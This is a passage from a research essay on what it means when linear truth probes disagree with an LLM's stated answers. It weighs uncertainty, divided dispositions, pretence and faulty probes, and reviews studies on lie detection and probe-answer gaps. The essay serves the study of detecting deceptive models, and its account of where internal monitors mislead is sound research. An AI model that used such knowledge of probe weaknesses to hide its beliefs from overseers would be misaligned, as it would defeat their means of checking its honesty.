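Of these explanations, only a middling credence would lead us to expect a score near 0.5 from a good probe. If the model were pretending, the score should be near 0. If the model were divided and had just stated the rule, the score should probably be high, because it treats the rule as true in that framing. Division or pretence could explain the 0.5 only if the probe were also imperfect in a particular way, for example if its score reflected both whether a statement is true and whether it is the answer the prompt calls for.

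The more often probes fail, the less likely it is that the score reflects a middling credence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a score between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.4 if the probe is uninformative, 0.6 if the model has a middling credence, and 0.1 under either division or pretence. If the four explanations were equally likely beforehand, such a score would raise the probability of a middling credence from 25% to 50% and that of an uninformative probe from 25% to 33%. But if the probe had never been tested on grammar, one might start with a 70% probability that it is uninformative and 10% for each of the other explanations. The score would then raise the probability of an uninformative probe to about 78% and that of a middling credence to only about 17%.

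### Tests that separate them

An uninformative probe is compatible with any state of the model, so for this case the table assumes that the model believes what it says. The bets concern the $1 ticket on the Spanish rule.

| | Uninformative probe | Middling credence | Divided dispositions | Pretence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | Firm yes | Firm, but may switch between yes and no | Firm, but the answer depends on the framing | Firm yes while the reason for pretending lasts |
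| Inferences from the rule | Draws them | Draws few, or wants to check first | Draws them in some framings and contradicts them in others | Draws them for its audience but does not rely on them elsewhere |
| Price of the ticket | Near $1 | Near 50 cents | Near $1 or near 0, depending on the framing | Near 0, if the bet is outside the pretence |
| Refitted probe | Near 1 | Near 0.5 | High in one framing, low in another | Near 0 |
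| Change of role | Still yes | Still wavers, and may hedge | Still divided | Firm no |

No single row is decisive. A model with a credence of 0.55 might say yes to every rewording because it always gives the more likely answer, so only its bets or its reluctance to draw conclusions would distinguish it from a believer. The refitted probe might be no better than the old one. A model playing a devout follower of the rule might bet as that character would, so the researcher has to make clear that the bet is not part of the performance.

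Suppose the model with the Spanish rule is a tutor in a language course, instructed to keep things simple for beginners. The probe that gave 0.5 was trained only on statements about cities. A researcher asks the tutor about the rule in 20 different wordings, and it firmly affirms the rule each time. This makes it less likely that the model has a credence of 0.5 and picks an answer at random, but it rules out little else.

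She then fits a new probe to equal numbers of true and false statements about grammar, none of them from the course. It gets an AUC of 0.95 on statements it has not seen, and gives the rule a score of 0.06. The old score now looks like an artifact of the old probe's training set. But the new score doesn't show that the model thinks the rule is false, because the probe may be using information that the model does not use.

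Next, she has the tutor translate 20 sentences about men whose job titles or political labels end in -ista. It uses the masculine article in 19, so it is using what it has learned about the exceptions and probably doesn't have a settled belief in the rule. Division and pretence both remain possible, since a teacher who simplifies a rule for beginners would still translate correctly.

To separate them, the researcher waits until the tutor has just stated the rule, then offers it the ticket and explains that no pupil will see the bet. A divided model should now pay close to a dollar, but the tutor refuses to pay more than 6 cents. When she removes the instruction to keep things simple and asks about the rule in new conversations, the model mentions exceptions in 19 out of 20. The best explanation is that it believed all along that the rule was false and was simplifying. Its answers to pupils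 are excused deviations, like stingy Joe's denial that he has any beer.

The model would have been divided if it had paid 95 cents for the ticket after stating the rule, and had kept affirming the rule without the instruction while using masculine articles in its translations. An intermediate credence would have been the better explanation if it had paid about 50 cents in both settings and asked to check before using an article.

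However, removing a role and asking again may prompt the model to form a view it did not hold before. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have a secret concept in mind. Researchers copied the conversation at different turns, asked the model what its secret was, and treated the answer as an existing belief. The paper objects that the answer may show only what the model favours at that point, and that the model need not have settled on anything beforehand. Similarly, the tutor might form a view about exceptions only when asked the neutral question. Internal evidence can avoid this problem, because the later question could not have produced a low probe score recorded while the tutor was stating the rule. The translations also help, since the model produced them while still in the role.

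A researcher who wants to detect lies must also decide how much evidence of belief to require. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which aims to detect statements that a model believes to be false, ascribes a belief if any one of three criteria is met. The criteria concern evidence in the context, answers to neutral questions, and beliefs instilled by training. This seems practical for a detector, but it could class a divided model as a liar. If the model denied the rule when asked neutrally but affirmed it during a lesson, the denial would count as its belief and the affirmation as a falsehood, even if no instruction or motive explained the difference.

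### Early comparisons of probes and answers

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, sorted disagreements between probes and answers into classes. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The test items were general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false assertions (CREAK). For each item, they compared the model's probabilities for the possible answers with a linear probe's.

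*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu et al., 2023) uses the term confabulation for cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. Where the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, it uses the term "deception", in quotation marks, without claiming that the model intends anything. Heterogeneity means that the probe and the model's answers do better on different questions, as when the probe is unsure and the model is confidently right. A probe score of 0.5 beside a confident answer is therefore confabulation if the answer is wrong and a sign of heterogeneity if it is right. These classes depend only on the two probabilities and the correct answer, so they don't show whether the model was unsure, divided or pretending.

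Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common only on CREAK, where the probe was often the one that was wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-J and the probe each got right, and the result of taking a weighted average of their probabilities.

| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J's answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
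| Weighted average | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Adding the model's answers to the probe helped noticeably on SciQ, so the answers contained some information that the probe lacked. They should not have helped if the probe had found a complete and more honest version of the model's opinion. Liu and colleagues infer that probes and answers use partly different routes through the model.

They also attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain questions, rather than to a larger number of confident, correct answers. Suppose a model is right on 50 of 100 hard questions but gives every answer a probability of 0.95, while a probe is right on 55 and gives its answers a probability of 0.55. The probe is slightly more accurate and much better calibrated, but it hasn't uncovered a body of facts that the model encoded but didn't output.

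Part of the probe's advantage came from training on labelled examples of each task, which the models had not received. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, its accuracy was 6.9% higher than that of a probe on the original model for SciQ and 4.0% higher for CREAK, but 1.7% lower for BoolQ. They also used only one prompt format for each experiment and thought that a better one might change the results substantially, especially on CREAK. Some of the models' wrong answers may therefore have been typical of only one framing.

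*Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap on questions about word meanings. It tested small BERT, GPT-2 and T5 models on whether a word meant the same thing in two sentences. The models' answers were right 49% to 53% of the time, close to guessing, while probes were right 58% to 65% of the time. In a version of T5 trained further on instructions, including this task, the accuracy of the answers rose from 50% to 59% and that of the probe from 65% to 68%. The original model had apparently not learned to use all the relevant information when it answered, which is a more ordinary explanation than a concealed opinion.

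### The gap on common misconceptions

Cho and colleagues compared an internal measure with Qwen2-7B-Instruct's own judgment of its answers. The internal measure compares the activations' distances from the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. To get the model's judgment, they showed it an answer, asked whether it was correct and recorded the probability of "Yes". The figures are AUCs on four sets of questions.

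| | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Internal measure | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

AUCs measure only ranking, so the first column doesn't mean that the model is about 48% confident in statements that score 93% based on its activations. The 0.477 is also not very stable, since another comparison in the same paper gives Qwen2-7B an AUC of 0.64 for the same kind of measure on TruthfulQA.

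The two measures are almost equally good on the three ordinary question sets and differ greatly only on TruthfulQA, whose questions are about common misconceptions. Cho and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the model confidently asserts the wrong answer there, so any measure based on its output reflects what it believes rather than what is correct. On this reading, the internal signal indicates that the model's belief is false.

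The reading makes a prediction that the published figures allow us to test roughly. Suppose the model firmly holds the misconception on a share m of the questions and the truth on the rest. It gives "Yes" the same high probability for every answer it holds and the same low one for every answer it rejects. A random correct answer then outranks a random incorrect one with probability (1 − m)², and the two tie with probability 2m(1 − m). Counting a tie as half,

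AUC = (1 − m)² + m(1 − m) = 1 − m.

An AUC of 0.477 would mean that the model held the misconception on about 52% of the questions. If it held nearly all the misconceptions, the AUC would be close to 0. In a separate experiment, the same model's free answers to TruthfulQA questions were wrong 56% of the time by a rough automatic measure, which fits the 52% estimate quite well.

A "Yes" probability unrelated to the model's opinion would also give an AUC of about 0.5. The good results on ordinary questions are evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out for misconceptions. A more direct test would check whether the model assigns a high probability of "Yes" to whichever answer it gives when asked freely, right or wrong.

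Other results support the claim that the model is firm about its errors. Cho and colleagues sampled five answers to each TruthfulQA question and found that semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. Five answers that all differed in meaning would give 1.61, so the sampled answers nearly always agreed, even when they were wrong. This agreement fits a settled false belief, but a model with a middling credence would also produce it if it nearly always gave the likelier answer.

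The claim about the internal signal is harder to assess because the signal's 0.929 depends on labels from TruthfulQA itself, whereas the model answered "Yes" or "No" without them. Labels can't fully explain the signal's score, since contrast-consistent search doesn't use them and still had an AUC of 0.80 for Qwen2-7B. But a measure fitted to TruthfulQA might detect that an answer sounds like a popular myth rather than that it is false.

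Cho and colleagues checked that their measure survived paraphrase, with an AUC of 0.926 on held-out questions. But their paraphrases only added openings such as "In other words" to the original answers, so anything myth-like about the answers would have survived too. Probes fitted to TruthfulQA also did worse than guessing on another dataset, HaluEval, with AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47. Probes fitted to HaluEval itself did almost perfectly, but their direction was nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA one. The TruthfulQA probes therefore don't detect a general marker of truth.

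These results are also hard to apply to the tutor because Cho and colleagues mostly measured the activations for answers they had supplied. On CommonsenseQA, the internal measure had an AUC of 0.957 for supplied answers but only 0.688 for answers the model had chosen itself. A score of 0.5 for a model's own confident answer is therefore weaker evidence than the headline figures suggest.

It also seems premature to equate the output with belief. The answer to a direct question is one disposition among many, and Cho and colleagues didn't test what the model infers from its misconceptions or how it would bet. In their example, a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the model then booked a hotel in Canberra for a visit to the national parliament, the information behind the internal signal would be affecting its behavior, and the model would be divided rather than simply wrong. If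 it booked a hotel in Sydney and planned everything else to match, their reading would be much more convincing.

### Later comparisons

More recent work suggests that information can look hidden because researchers record only a model's final choice. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model was asked whether conclusions followed from premises. A single change in meaning made half the conclusions invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet the gap between its logits for "YES" and "NO" tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, with an AUC of 0.887.

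For example, a gap of 4 would give "YES" a probability of 0.98 against "NO", and a gap of 2 would give it 0.88. The model would answer yes in both cases, but the difference would distinguish the valid conclusion from the invalid one without a probe. Before looking for a hidden opinion, the tutor should therefore compare the probability of a yes to the rule with the probability of a yes to similar false rules, since a high probability may mean little if the model gives one to every rule.

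*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) makes a similar comparison on physics problems. It uses a probe to predict which families of problems a model is prone to answer with a shortcut. The probe's AUC was 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output. With only 135 families, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may have had no advantage. The probe did much better than predictors based on the text of the problems, but that is a less demanding comparison.

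Finally, a mismatch may arise because the researcher takes the two measurements at different times. *Not One Belief* followed a fixed probe through conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, using controlled user turns, and found that the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. If a user disputes the Spanish rule and the tutor begins to give way, the score may fall along with the tutor's commitment to the rule. A researcher who compared the tutor's first answer with a score from after the objection could find a firm yes beside a 0.5, although the model was never in both states at once.
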